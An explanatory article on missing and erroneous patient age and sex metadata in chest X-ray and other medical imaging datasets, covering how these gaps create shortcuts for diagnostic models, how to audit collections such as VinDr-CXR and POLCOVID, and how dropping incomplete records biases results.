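# Missing age and sex data in medical imaging datasets, and why they matter for diagnostic models

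## How age and sex affect diagnosis from chest X-rays

Researchers build and test diagnostic software on medical imaging datasets, which are collections of X-rays, scans and photographs. Many of these datasets omit patients' ages and sexes or record them wrongly. Age and sex are correlated with disease and also change how a healthy body looks, so software can pick up on them instead of the illness. Without this information, nobody can check whether it has. Doctors routinely consider both, but developers often do not. The IT University of Copenhagen, describing a research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, reported that 90% of the diagnostic algorithms at a recent conference were presented without mentioning such information, partly because the datasets did not include it.

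Much of the research concerns chest X-rays, the most common radiological examination in the world (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, *In the Picture*, 2025).

### What a collection contains

A chest X-ray collection has images, labels and metadata. A label is the answer a model learns to give for an image, such as "cardiomegaly present" (an enlarged heart). In some collections, radiologists label the images directly. In others, software extracts the labels from written reports, which is cheaper but introduces errors. Metadata is the information stored with an image: the patient's age and sex, the scanner, and the view (the direction the X-rays passed through the body). Hospitals store images in the standard DICOM format, whose header has fields for age and sex.

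ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, with finding labels, a patient number, age, sex and view, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### From an image to a decision

A classifier is a model that turns the pixels of an image into a long list of numbers and combines them into a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares the model's scores with the labels on many thousands of images and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This procedure does not distinguish signs of disease from anything else in the image that predicts the label.

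The developer turns scores into decisions by choosing a decision threshold. The model calls an image positive if its score is at or above that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an image that scores 0.62 for cardiomegaly counts as positive. Four measures describe how well the model performs.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of images with the finding that the model calls positive | true positives ÷ all images with the finding |
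| False positive rate | Share of images without the finding that the model calls positive; one minus specificity | false positives ÷ all images without the finding |
| Precision | Share of positive calls that are correct | true positives ÷ all positive calls |
| AUROC | Probability that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it | from the scores alone, with ties counting half; no threshold needed |

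An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it may not reflect errors that patients would notice. If a model's scores run a little higher for all women than for all men, it may rank patients equally well within each sex, but at a single threshold healthy women can get false alarms more often than healthy men. In PadChest, a large Spanish collection, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found a significant sex difference in AUROC in 8 of 54 models and in false positive rate in 46 of them.

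### Three routes from age and sex to the label

Age and sex change how common a disease is, how a healthy chest looks, and which patients get an X-ray and what label it receives. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, gave a formal account of why such links matter. They split the image into features that the disease causes, X_Z, and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to, X_A. With Y for the label, a collection is unbiased in their sense when

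P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

The equality means that once the disease features are known, the features that reveal age or sex (X_A) add nothing to the prediction. It fails if age or sex causally affects how common the disease is, how it looks or how it is labelled. Training the model to reduce error will then push it towards using X_A.

Classifiers can infer a patient's age group and sex from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish patients aged 60 and over from younger ones, and reported an AUROC of 0.92 in CheXpert and 0.93 in MIMIC-CXR, two large American datasets. For distinguishing men from women, the AUROC was 0.98 and 0.99. A diagnostic model can therefore still pick up age from the images after the age column is deleted, but researchers can no longer use that column to check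 the model's results by age.

#### How common the disease is

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in PadChest, cardiomegaly and signs of chronic obstructive lung disease are markedly more common in older patients, while the label "Normal" is far more common in younger ones. In the same dataset, the "Normal" rate was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher in women than in men throughout 2009–2017. Findings seem less consistently linked to sex than to age, since *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found higher rates in older patients but similar rates in men and women.

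Age is a confounder when it is related to both the image and the diagnosis, because it can make an irrelevant image feature look diagnostic. For example, if older patients tend to have both thinner bones and enlarged hearts, a model can lower its error by raising its cardiomegaly score whenever the ribs look thin, even though thinning bones do not enlarge the heart.

Prevalence also affects how often a model's positive calls are correct, even if the model works equally well at every age. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% at all ages. Then 57% of its positive calls are correct in a group where 25% of patients have the disease, but only 17% are correct in a group where 5% have it.

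#### What a healthy chest looks like

Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. According to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać, 2021), the normal range in adults is 0.42 to 0.50, and a higher value may indicate cardiomegaly. The paper cites a study of almost 2,000 patients in Ghana in which the ratio rose with age and was slightly higher in women (0.467) than in men (0.459).

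The adult limit for the ratio of heart width to chest width doesn't apply to infants. Oregon Health & Science University's reference table, *Pediatric Radiology Normal Measurements* (2001), gives a mean ratio of 0.55 in the first three weeks of life, 0.58 at four to seven weeks, when anything up to 0.70 is normal, and 0.53 at one year. The ratio settles below 0.50 after the age of seven. A baby's heart lies more crosswise in the chest, and infants' X-rays tend to be taken as they breathe out, which makes the heart look wider. The thymus, a gland in front of the heart, is also large in young children, so *Intrathoracic tuberculous lymphadenopathy in children* advises against using the width of the central chest to look for swollen lymph nodes in them. A model trained only on adult X-rays has no examples from which to learn these differences.

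The aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, changes with age too. In OHSU's formulas for CT scans, one standard aortic diameter grows by about 0.7 mm a year in childhood, from roughly 12 mm at birth to 23 mm at age 16. A wide aorta can also be normal late in life.

Sex affects chest X-rays mainly through breast tissue, which casts a shadow over the lower lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that this shadow can hide a lung opacity or be mistaken for one, even by radiologists. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) tested whether the shadow explains why models do worse on women by cropping the breasts out of images from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The performance gaps remained and differed considerably between the two datasets, which suggests that they stem more from how each dataset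 was assembled than from anatomy. The experiment did not show how much breast tissue helps a model recognise a patient's sex.

Jones and colleagues describe a related case in which the disease itself looks different across groups. For example, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs.

#### Who gets an X-ray, and what label it receives

A chest X-ray dataset includes only patients whom a hospital chose to X-ray, and their condition affects how the images are taken. Patients who can stand usually get a posteroanterior (PA) view, in which the X-rays enter from the back. Patients too ill to leave their beds get an anteroposterior (AP) view, taken from the front with a portable machine. The heart looks larger in AP views because it sits near the front of the chest and the portable machine is closer to the patient. Very sick patients also often can't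 take a deep breath, so their lungs look narrower around the heart. Truszkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, on PA views only. If a hospital's bedside patients are mostly old, then old age, AP views and large heart shadows will occur together in its data, whatever the true size of the hearts.

The label given to a chest X-ray can also depend on the patient's age and on which radiologist reads it. Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention is better than cure*, found low agreement among the radiologists who had annotated one set of chest X-rays. One explanation, from the radiologist on their team, was that some annotators mark an enlarged aorta as abnormal while others accept it as normal for an older patient.

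Jones and Glocker tested how much skewed labelling harms a model, using eleven combinations of dataset and attribute that covered chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. They relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, and tested them all on clean labels. Where a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart (an AUROC below 0.9), the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the models applied what they had learned from the other group to the mislabelled one. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to tell apart. The AUROC was above 0.9 for every chest X-ray combination. So if the people or programs labelling a chest X-ray collection tend to miss disease in women, a model can learn to miss it in women too, while remaining accurate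 for men.

### When age is evidence and when it is a shortcut

A model can still have good reason to use a patient's age. Jones and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a recognised risk factor, a link that will still hold when the model is used in a clinic. Forcing the model to disregard age-related features of a brain scan would make its predictions worse, and they suggest that developers may need to supply the patient's age if the model cannot infer it from the scan. They also consider it legitimate for doctors diagnosing osteoporosis to take age into account and reach different diagnoses from the same features.

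Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the link would still hold where the model will be used, without the distortions in the training data. A link that exists only because a research team took its diseased patients from an adult ward and its healthy ones from a children's hospital would not hold. Both kinds of link can produce identical data, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data were collected.

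How a model should use age also depends on what the label describes. If the label is a disease that an X-ray can only suggest, age should affect the model's estimate of how likely the disease is. If the label is a visible finding, such as an enlarged heart, age helps determine what size is normal, but being old is not evidence that the heart is enlarged. A model that raises its score for such a finding in every old patient is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. This causes false alarms for healthy old people and missed diagnoses for sick young people.

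Even when a model correctly links age to a finding, that link may be of little use to a doctor who already knows the patient's age. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) make this argument about everything known before the X-ray. They used discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays to estimate each patient's probability of having each finding, then paired images with and without the finding whose probabilities nearly matched. The image model did substantially worse on these pairs than on the ordinary test set, so part of its apparent skill may have come from inferring what the notes already contained. They could not rule out a simpler explanation, that high-risk patients with and without the finding are hard to tell apart. Age is also only one part of this context, so the result does not measure how much a model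 relies on age in particular.

### A model that knows only age

A model can detect many cases of a disease by recognising age alone. Suppose that, of 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 are of people under 50, of whom 5% (25) have the disease, and 500 are of people aged 50 or over, of whom 25% (125) do. A model that has learned only to recognise whether a patient is 50 or over, and labels every such image positive, would correctly identify 125 of the 150 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 83%, and 475 of the 850 healthy patients, a specificity of 56%.

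The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The model ranks the pair correctly when the diseased patient is in the older group and the healthy one is in the younger group, which happens with probability 125/150 × 475/850, or about 0.47. In another 0.46 of pairs, both patients are in the same age group, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore about 0.47 + 0.23, or 0.70, which a developer might mistake for a weak but real ability to see signs of the disease.

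The model's apparent accuracy disappears when the results are split by age. Every image within an age group has the same score, so the AUROC in each group is 0.5. The model misses all 25 diseased patients under 50 and gives a false alarm for all 375 healthy patients over 50. A second model that responded to a true sign of the disease, with 83% sensitivity and 56% specificity in both groups, would have the same overall results. Without the age field, nobody could tell the two models apart, although the first would miss every case in a clinic for students.

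Real models fall between these extremes. In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) tested three image models on ChestX-ray14, two general-purpose and one trained on chest X-rays. Each had a simple classifier on top to detect either cardiomegaly or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Among patients with no finding, the disease scores still rose with age, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.27. When Sharma erased the directions in the models' internal numbers that encode age and sex, and retrained the classifiers, AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.026.

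Such a fall has two possible causes. The classifier may have been using age and sex as a shortcut, or the disease may alter the image in the same way as ageing, so that erasing age also erases some signs of the disease. To tell which, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age, then repeated the erasure. Age and sex don't predict the label in these pairs, so the classifier can't use them as a shortcut, but erasing them would still cause a fall if the effects of ageing and disease overlapped. The fall disappeared, to within the test's resolution of 0.005. For cardiomegaly, a small fall remained after matching on age alone and disappeared only after matching on sex too.

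Based on this evidence, the models used age and sex as shortcuts to a modest extent. The test would have missed overlaps below the resolution, and the pairing did not account for hospital or scanner.

### Why the fields are missing

Often age and sex stay in the hospital's records because the team assembling a dataset exports only the images and labels. Sometimes they are available, but in a separate database. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists age and sex as available for CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, but not for MIMIC-CXR. Yet Jones and Glocker were able to group MIMIC-CXR's patients by both, and Wang and colleagues linked its images to hospital records in a companion database, MIMIC-IV.

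Age and sex may also be missing for privacy reasons. De-identification removes or alters details that could reveal who a patient is. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, points out that these details sometimes include age and sex. Removing them lowers the risk that someone will recognise a patient but makes the data harder to audit.

Age and sex data can also be lost when images are converted to another format or datasets are merged. Ordinary image formats such as PNG have no standard field for a patient's age, so converting a DICOM file to one of them discards the age unless someone saves the header separately. In brain imaging, which has its own formats, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues call the conversion from DICOM complex and error-prone. Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray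 images*, found neither age nor sex in COVID-QU, a large merged dataset, although one of its sources, PadChest, records both.

Finally, a recorded value can be wrong. Hryniewska and colleagues found letters in place of numbers, ages of 0 and an age of 238 in images from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, and the ChestX-ray14 study mentioned earlier dropped 16 rows with implausible ages. Errors like these are easy to catch, but a range check would miss a 45-year-old entered as 54. In the invented example, that error would move the patient into the other group.

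## Checking which ages and sexes a collection records

An auditor needs to know how often a collection's ages and sexes are missing or wrong, and whether the gaps are related to the diagnosis. Gaps that mostly affect healthy patients will distort any result that uses only the complete records.

VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese chest X-ray collection, shows most of these problems. In December 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, released 18,000 X-rays from the collection and offered $50,000 in prizes for software to locate and name abnormalities in them. More than 1,300 teams entered. Hryniewska and colleagues audited the 15,000 labeled training images.

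### Absent and impossible values

The first step is to count the images with an empty field, separately for age and sex. In an audit of the VinDr-CXR training images, 68% had no recorded age and 17% had no recorded sex. The audit also counted values of the wrong type, such as letters, as missing.

A valid DICOM age is three digits followed by a letter for the unit: D for days, W for weeks, M for months or Y for years. A program that deletes the letter and reads the number as years will record an 11-month-old ("011M") as an 11-year-old, and one that accepts only digits will reject every valid age. It is safer to convert the units first and then count as malformed only the values that are still unreadable.

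The second step is to find values that no patient in the collection could have. In VinDr-CXR, these include the zeros and the age of 238 already mentioned. The age field was filled in for 32% of the images, but Hryniewska and colleagues found ages between 1 and 99 for only 25%. The other 7% or so, roughly 1,050 images, had unusable numbers that a count of empty fields would miss.

An age of zero is the hardest value to judge, because it is correct for a baby under one year old, but software also often writes 0 when it has no value. The number of zeros usually shows which explanation is right, since a collection of adult X-rays might include the occasional baby but not hundreds. Checking a sample of the images also helps, because a baby's chest looks very different from an adult's. Very high ages need a cut-off. An age of 238 is clearly wrong, but 118 is only extremely unlikely, since the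 longest verified human life lasted 122 years. Auditors should publish the limit they choose and the number of values it removed.

Neither step catches a wrong age that looks plausible, but patient numbers can expose some of these errors. If a collection has several X-rays of the same person, the recorded sex should rarely change and the age should never fall from one visit to the next. This check is possible on ChestX-ray14, which has patient numbers, but not on VinDr-CXR, which has none according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*.

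### "Other" and "unknown"

The DICOM field for sex accepts M for male, F for female and O for other, and it can be empty. Of the VinDr-CXR training images, 26% were marked M, 23% F and 34% O, and 17% had no value. So 83% of the images had a value, but an auditor could use only 49% to compare men and women.

An O can mean that a patient is neither male nor female, but it can also come from a technician who skipped the question or from software that required a value. In VinDr-CXR, a third of all patients are marked O, which is far too many for the first explanation, so the code probably means "unknown" in most cases. Where O is rare, it may well describe patients who are neither male nor female, and merging it with the empty fields would lose that information. The auditor should count O separately and ask the team that built the collection what it means. *Race and gender differences in medical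 imaging models* treated the O in PadChest, the Spanish collection, as missing, but excluded those images only from the comparison between the sexes.

Published summaries can hide how many values are unusable. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the collection, gives the training set as 52.21% male and 47.79% female. According to a note under the table, these percentages cover only the X-rays for which the patient's sex and age were known. They agree with the audit, in which men slightly outnumbered women, but they describe at most half of the images. Any summary of age or sex should state how many images it covers.

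### Children in adult collections

The labels in VinDr-CXR are meant for adults. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to remove children's X-rays, side views and images of other body parts, and ten people then looked through the images one by one. Hryniewska and colleagues still found 107 images of patients aged 1 to 17 in the training set.

The collection probably contains more than 107 images of children. Those 107 make up 2.9% of the roughly 3,750 images with a valid age. If children were equally common among the other 11,250 images, which have no valid age, there would be about 320 more. This is a rough guess, because the images without valid ages may come from a different group of patients.

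Hryniewska and colleagues recommend removing children's images from the collection. Children differ from adults in anatomy, and staff position their hands differently for the X-ray, so a model could learn to recognise children from either difference. Filtering by age removes only the images where age is recorded. The rest have to be found by eye or with a better classifier.

This count is needed even when a collection comes with a written description, because the description can be wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes ChestX-ray14 as containing only adults. But in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 5,402 ChestX-ray14 images in the age band 0 to 18, nearly 5% of the total. They counted 5,529 in PadChest, 103 in CheXpert and none in MIMIC-CXR.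 Some of these patients may have been exactly 18, and therefore adults, and some ages recorded as 0 may have been placeholders.

### Comparing the gaps with diagnoses and annotators

After counting the missing values, the auditor compares how common they are across diagnoses, annotators, hospitals and scanners. For diagnoses, a table of counts is enough, with one row for images that have an age, one for images that don't, and columns for images with and without a finding. If missing ages are unrelated to the diagnosis, the share of images with a finding should be about the same in both rows.

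Three radiologists read each VinDr-CXR training image, from a team of 17 who appear in the label file as R1 to R17. Hryniewska and colleagues found that the team split into three groups:

- R1 to R7 marked almost no disease. R2 marked three findings and the other six marked none. Most of their images had no age, and the sex was either missing or "other".
- R8 to R10 each read more than 6,000 images, and together they marked 95% of all the findings.
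- R11 to R17 each read fewer than 2,000 images, most of them without findings. Most of these images had a usable sex.

Among the images that R1 to R7 read, those missing an age were almost always labeled "no finding". Statisticians call this informative missingness, which means that the absence of a value is related to the diagnosis.

The missing ages cannot have influenced the radiologists, because Nguyen and colleagues gave them no clinical information about the patients. A more likely explanation is that the images arrived in batches. For example, one batch might have come from a clinic that does routine health checks and whose software dropped the ages when it exported the files. Nearly everyone in that batch would be healthy. If the same seven radiologists read the whole batch, missing ages, those radiologists and the label "no finding" would occur together, although none caused the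 others. The audit did not establish where the images came from, so this clinic is hypothetical.

Alternatively, R1 to R7 may have read carelessly and missed disease. The radiologist on the auditing team checked ten "no finding" images from each of the 17 annotators. The label was wrong in 9 of 70 images from R1 to R7, in 5 of 30 from R8 to R10, and in 18 of 70 from R11 to R17. The samples are small, but they show no sign that R1 to R7 missed more disease than their colleagues, so most of their patients were probably healthy.

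A model given the metadata along with the image can use this pattern by treating an empty age field as evidence of health. If it is given only the image, it can still learn to recognise the batch, for instance from how a scanner processes its pictures. Hryniewska and colleagues found that 17% of the images used a reversed grey scale, in which the lowest pixel value means white instead of black. Such technical differences belong in the cross-tabulation too, because a model may detect them even without the header. The first shortcut would fail in a hospital that records every patient's age, and the second in one that uses another scanner.

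Assigning images to radiologists at random would have prevented the link with annotators. Nguyen and colleagues write that they shuffled the images randomly before assigning them, but the audit found that the shares of diseased patients and missing ages differed between radiologists. Shuffling the whole collection together would have made those shares similar, so the team probably shuffled the images within batches. Nobody can repeat the check on the test set, because its published labels do not identify the radiologists.

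### How the fields were produced

A dataset's own paper may explain the gaps that an audit finds. Nguyen and colleagues collected more than 100,000 X-rays taken between 2018 and 2020 at two hospitals in Hanoi. To protect patients' privacy, they ran a script that deleted names, dates of birth, patient numbers and examination dates from the DICOM headers. The script kept only the few fields they considered necessary for processing the images.

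Nobody can recalculate an age from the released files, because the dates of birth and examination are gone. It is also unclear from the description why only some headers still contain the age. The hospitals may have filled in the field inconsistently, or the script may have treated files from different scanners differently.

The authors write that they removed identifying information "or replaced [it] with random values". If they replaced any ages or sexes this way, the random values could look normal and pass every check described so far, which is a reason to ask them whether they did.

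### How later studies treat the odd ages

Researchers who use VinDr-CXR have to decide how to handle its zeros, impossible ages and missing values. Four recent studies handled them differently.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, report a recorded age for only 4,234 of the 18,000 images and a recorded sex for 8,608. Their youngest age band starts above 0, so an image with an age of 0 falls into no band but still counts towards the model's overall results.

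*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* treated a recorded age of 238 as missing but placed five patients with recorded ages of 118 to 124 in the oldest band, 80 and over. Five records hardly affect a large group but could matter in a small one. The study's youngest band, "younger than 40", has no lower limit, and such a band includes every age recorded as 0 unless the researchers remove the zeros first.

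Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings in 1,500 test images. Only 49% of the images had a usable value for sex, and 69% had no age. The researchers kept missing and uninformative values in their counts but left them out of the main comparison between the sexes where appropriate. The images contained just 56 positive examples of the rare findings, and many of the groups they wanted to compare had five or fewer. With so few cases, every missing field makes it harder to tell whether a model misses disease more often in one group than in another.

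Yang and colleagues dropped every image with a missing age or sex, which reduced VinDr-CXR to 5,323 images, 1,298 of them in the 0 to 18 age band. But Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found only 4,234 usable ages in the entire collection, so at least 1,089 of the 5,323 images must have had a value that they did not accept as an age. These values were most likely ages recorded as zero. If so, the band contained only about 200 real children and teenagers, and more than four-fifths of it consisted of people of unknown age, most of them probably adults.

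The same zeros may have affected the collection's own summary. Nguyen and colleagues give the median age as 43.77 in the training set and 31.80 in the test set. The median of ages in whole years is always a whole number or ends in .5, so these figures may be means. Estimated from the midpoints of Yang and colleagues' age bands, the mean age is about 42 with the roughly 1,089 zeros included and about 53 without them. Both published figures are well below 53, which fits better if the zeros were counted as real ages, although the patients in the test set may simply have been younger.

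Deleting records with empty fields does not remove impossible values. Yang and colleagues kept all 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, and their five age bands add up to that number. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* removed 16 implausible ages from the same collection, so these seem to have ended up in one of the five bands. Sixteen images are too few to make a practical difference there, but in VinDr-CXR the same procedure appears to account for most of one age group.

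### Why a value is missing

The right way to handle a gap depends on why it is there. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

| Type | Meaning | Example | What the data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Every image has the same chance of lacking an age | A disk fault wipes the age from a random tenth of the files | The data can disprove it but never prove it |
| Missing at random | The chance depends only on things the collection records | One hospital often leaves out the age, and the collection lists the hospital | The data cannot tell it apart from "missing not at random" |
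| Missing not at random | The chance depends on the missing age itself, even among patients with the same recorded details | A script deletes every age over 89, which US privacy rules treat as identifying | Proof requires outside information |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. They only have to be unrelated to the missing value once the recorded information is taken into account. In symbols, let R be 1 if the collection records the patient's age and 0 if it does not. Let A be the true age and W everything that the collection records for every image, such as the diagnosis and the hospital. An age is missing completely at random if

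P(R = 1 | A, W) = P(R = 1),

and missing at random if

P(R = 1 | A, W) = P(R = 1 | W).

If the chance still depends on A after accounting for W, the age is missing not at random.

*POLCOVID* (Suwalska, Tobiasz and colleagues, 2022) describes a Polish collection of 4,809 chest X-rays from 15 hospitals, gathered in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of these, 2,426 are normal, 1,236 are of patients with COVID-19 and 1,147 are of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The hospitals uploaded each image with a diagnosis, and added the patient's age, sex and smoking history when they had them. Age is missing for 52.47% of the normal images but only 21.68% of the COVID-19 images. Sex is missing for 53.13% and 24.84%, respectively.

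These figures show that ages are not missing completely at random. If they were, the two groups would lack ages about equally often. The difference is 31 percentage points, about 18 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), assuming the images are independent.

Chance therefore does not explain why more ages are missing from the normal group, but differences between hospitals could. The Silesian Hospital in Cieszyn and the national cancer institute in Warsaw supplied 1,631 of the 2,426 normal images and only 3 of the 1,236 COVID-19 images. If these two hospitals often left out the age, the normal group would have more missing ages even if each hospital recorded age equally often for its healthy and sick patients. The POLCOVID metadata identify the hospital for every image, so a user can check this. The specialist hospital in Wroclaw is useful for this check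 because it contributed 333 normal and 349 COVID-19 images. If ages are missing equally often in both groups there, and in other hospitals with a similar mix, differences between hospitals probably explain the overall pattern.

An auditor can try different assumptions about the missing ages and see how much the age difference between groups changes, since the recorded ages can't show whether the normal patients without a recorded age were older or younger than the others. The normal patients with a recorded age were 54.3 years old on average, and the COVID-19 patients were 64.5, a difference of about 10 years. If the normal patients without a recorded age averaged 45, the whole normal group would average 49.4, and the difference would grow to 15 years. If they averaged 65, it would shrink to less than 5. Both calculations assume that the COVID-19 average is right, although more than a fifth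 of those ages are missing too.

To narrow the range, someone has to find some of the missing ages. For instance, a hospital could look up the ages of a random sample of the patients whose ages are missing, and compare those patients with the ones whose ages it recorded. The sample must be random because the records that are easiest to find may belong to unusual patients, such as those who came back many times.

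### Dropping incomplete records

The simplest way to deal with gaps is complete-case analysis, which drops every record that lacks a needed value. Yang and colleagues did this with all five of their collections. The method is easy to describe, but it can change the mix of patients.

Take the normal and COVID-19 images in POLCOVID, and drop those without an age:

| | Normal | COVID-19 | Total | COVID-19 share |
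|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 2,426 | 1,236 | 3,662 | 1,236 ÷ 3,662 = 33.8% |
| Images without an age | 1,273 | 268 | 1,541 | 17.4% |
| Images with an age | 1,153 | 968 | 2,121 | 968 ÷ 2,121 = 45.6% |

The share of COVID-19 images rises from about 34% to about 46%, although no patient's diagnosis has changed. More generally, if a share p of the images has the disease, and the field is complete for a share c₁ of the diseased patients and c₀ of the healthy ones, the share of disease among the complete records is

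p × c₁ ÷ (p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₀).

The share stays the same only if c₁ equals c₀. In POLCOVID, c₁ is 0.783 and c₀ is 0.475, so a COVID-19 image is about 1.65 times as likely as a normal one to remain after the deletion.

Requiring more fields can make the distortion worse. Smoking status is missing for 93% of the normal images and 68% of the COVID-19 images. A researcher who required it would keep 159 normal and 396 COVID-19 images, and the COVID-19 share of the dataset would rise to 71%.

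Deleting the images without an age can change some of a model's test results and not others. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% on the full set. It will correctly flag 989 of the 1,236 COVID-19 images and wrongly flag 485 of the 2,426 normal ones, so its precision is 989 out of 1,474, or 67%. If both rates stay the same on the images with an age, it will flag 774 COVID-19 images and 231 normal ones, and its precision will be 774 out of 1,005, or 77%. Precision rises even though the model has not improved, because the deletion removes more normal images, the only possible source of false alarms, than COVID-19 images.

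Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC are safer because they do not depend on how common the disease is. They stay correct on average if, among patients with the same diagnosis, whether an age is missing is unrelated to the model's score for the image. That is a strong assumption when particular hospitals omit ages. If those hospitals also have older scanners, dropping their images removes some of the hardest cases, and the model may look better on all three measures.

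Even when ages are missing completely at random, deleting the images without a recorded age wastes data. In the POLCOVID example, it discards 42% of the images, which widens the margin of error by about 31%.

Training only on complete records has a similar effect. The ratio of COVID-19 images to normal ones rises from 0.51 in the full set to 0.84 in the complete records. A model trained on these records will tend to give higher COVID-19 scores than one trained on the full set, and it will raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

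Researchers can keep more of their data by excluding an image only from the analyses that need the missing field. An X-ray with no recorded age can still help train an image model and measure its overall accuracy. Hryniewska and colleagues treated "missing" as its own group when they compared their model's precision by age and by sex. Such a group has no medical meaning, but if a model performs very differently on it, the missing data is probably connected to something the model has learned.

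Even when images without a recorded age are kept, comparisons between age groups can include only patients whose age was recorded. Anyone who publishes such a comparison should also report the share of missing ages for each diagnosis, so that readers can judge how much the included patients might differ from those left out.

### What the main chest collections record

The large public collections of chest X-rays differ widely in what they record. In the table, the figures for ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest are minimums because they are based on the number of images Yang and colleagues kept after dropping incomplete records. For CheXpert, they also dropped images without a recorded race. The figures for VinDr-CXR are from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, and those for POLCOVID are from Suwalska and colleagues. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report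 Generation* (2026) provides the figures for MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray, a collection from Indiana.

| Collection | Images | With an age | With a sex | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 100% | 100% | A few implausible ages; thousands of images of children |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 103 images in the band 0 to 18 |
| PadChest | 160,868 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Sex "O"; thousands of images of children |
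| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 94.6% of patients | 94.6% of patients | Both fields come from linked hospital records |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | 24% | 48% | Zeros, impossible ages, sex "O", and gaps that follow the annotators |
| POLCOVID | 4,809 | 57% | 55% | Gaps that follow the diagnosis |
| IU X-ray | 7,470 | None | None | No check by age or sex is possible |

Even when a high percentage of values are recorded, they may be wrong or may not mean the same thing everywhere. For MIMIC-CXR, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* used each patient's age at first hospital admission, which can be years before a particular X-ray, and found that 47.6% of patients were 60 or over. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* counted images instead of patients and found that 59% came from people aged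 60 or over. The second figure may be higher because patients were older by the time of later X-rays, or because older patients had more X-rays each. An audit should therefore specify whether it counts patients or images, and which date it uses to determine age.

In one study of 60,547 MIMIC-CXR patients, age and sex were both unavailable for 3,277 (5.4%). That share is much smaller than in VinDr-CXR or POLCOVID, but these patients may also differ from the rest. A user can look for differences by comparing how common each finding is among patients with and without a linked record.

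Gaps are even more common in cancer imaging. Researchers often train models on scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive, a large public collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, Dulaney and Virostko (2024) reviewed the 179 human studies it held in April 2023. Only 43% reported patients' sex and 41.9% reported their age. Among lung cancer studies, 50% reported sex and 42.3% reported age.

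Much of this information may exist outside the archive. The National Institutes of Health funded many of the studies, and it requires researchers to report the sex of the people they enrol. The archive's upload process also includes a de-identification step with an option to keep age and sex. Dulaney and Virostko suggest making that option the default and asking the teams behind existing studies for the missing details. The share of studies that gave age and sex had already risen significantly between 2011 and 2023.

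## Finding patients' ages in merged collections

If a collection lacks patients' ages, developers can sometimes find them in its sources. If they can find out which hospital an image came from, they can often learn the ages of the patients there, or at least the range. This is most useful for merged collections, where the images with each label may come from a different hospital and therefore from patients of a different age.

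Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers wanted to train models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, but few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public. They combined the available ones with older X-rays of healthy people and of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. In some of the merged collections, nearly all the patients with COVID-19 were adults, and everyone else was a small child.

### Tracing each image to its source

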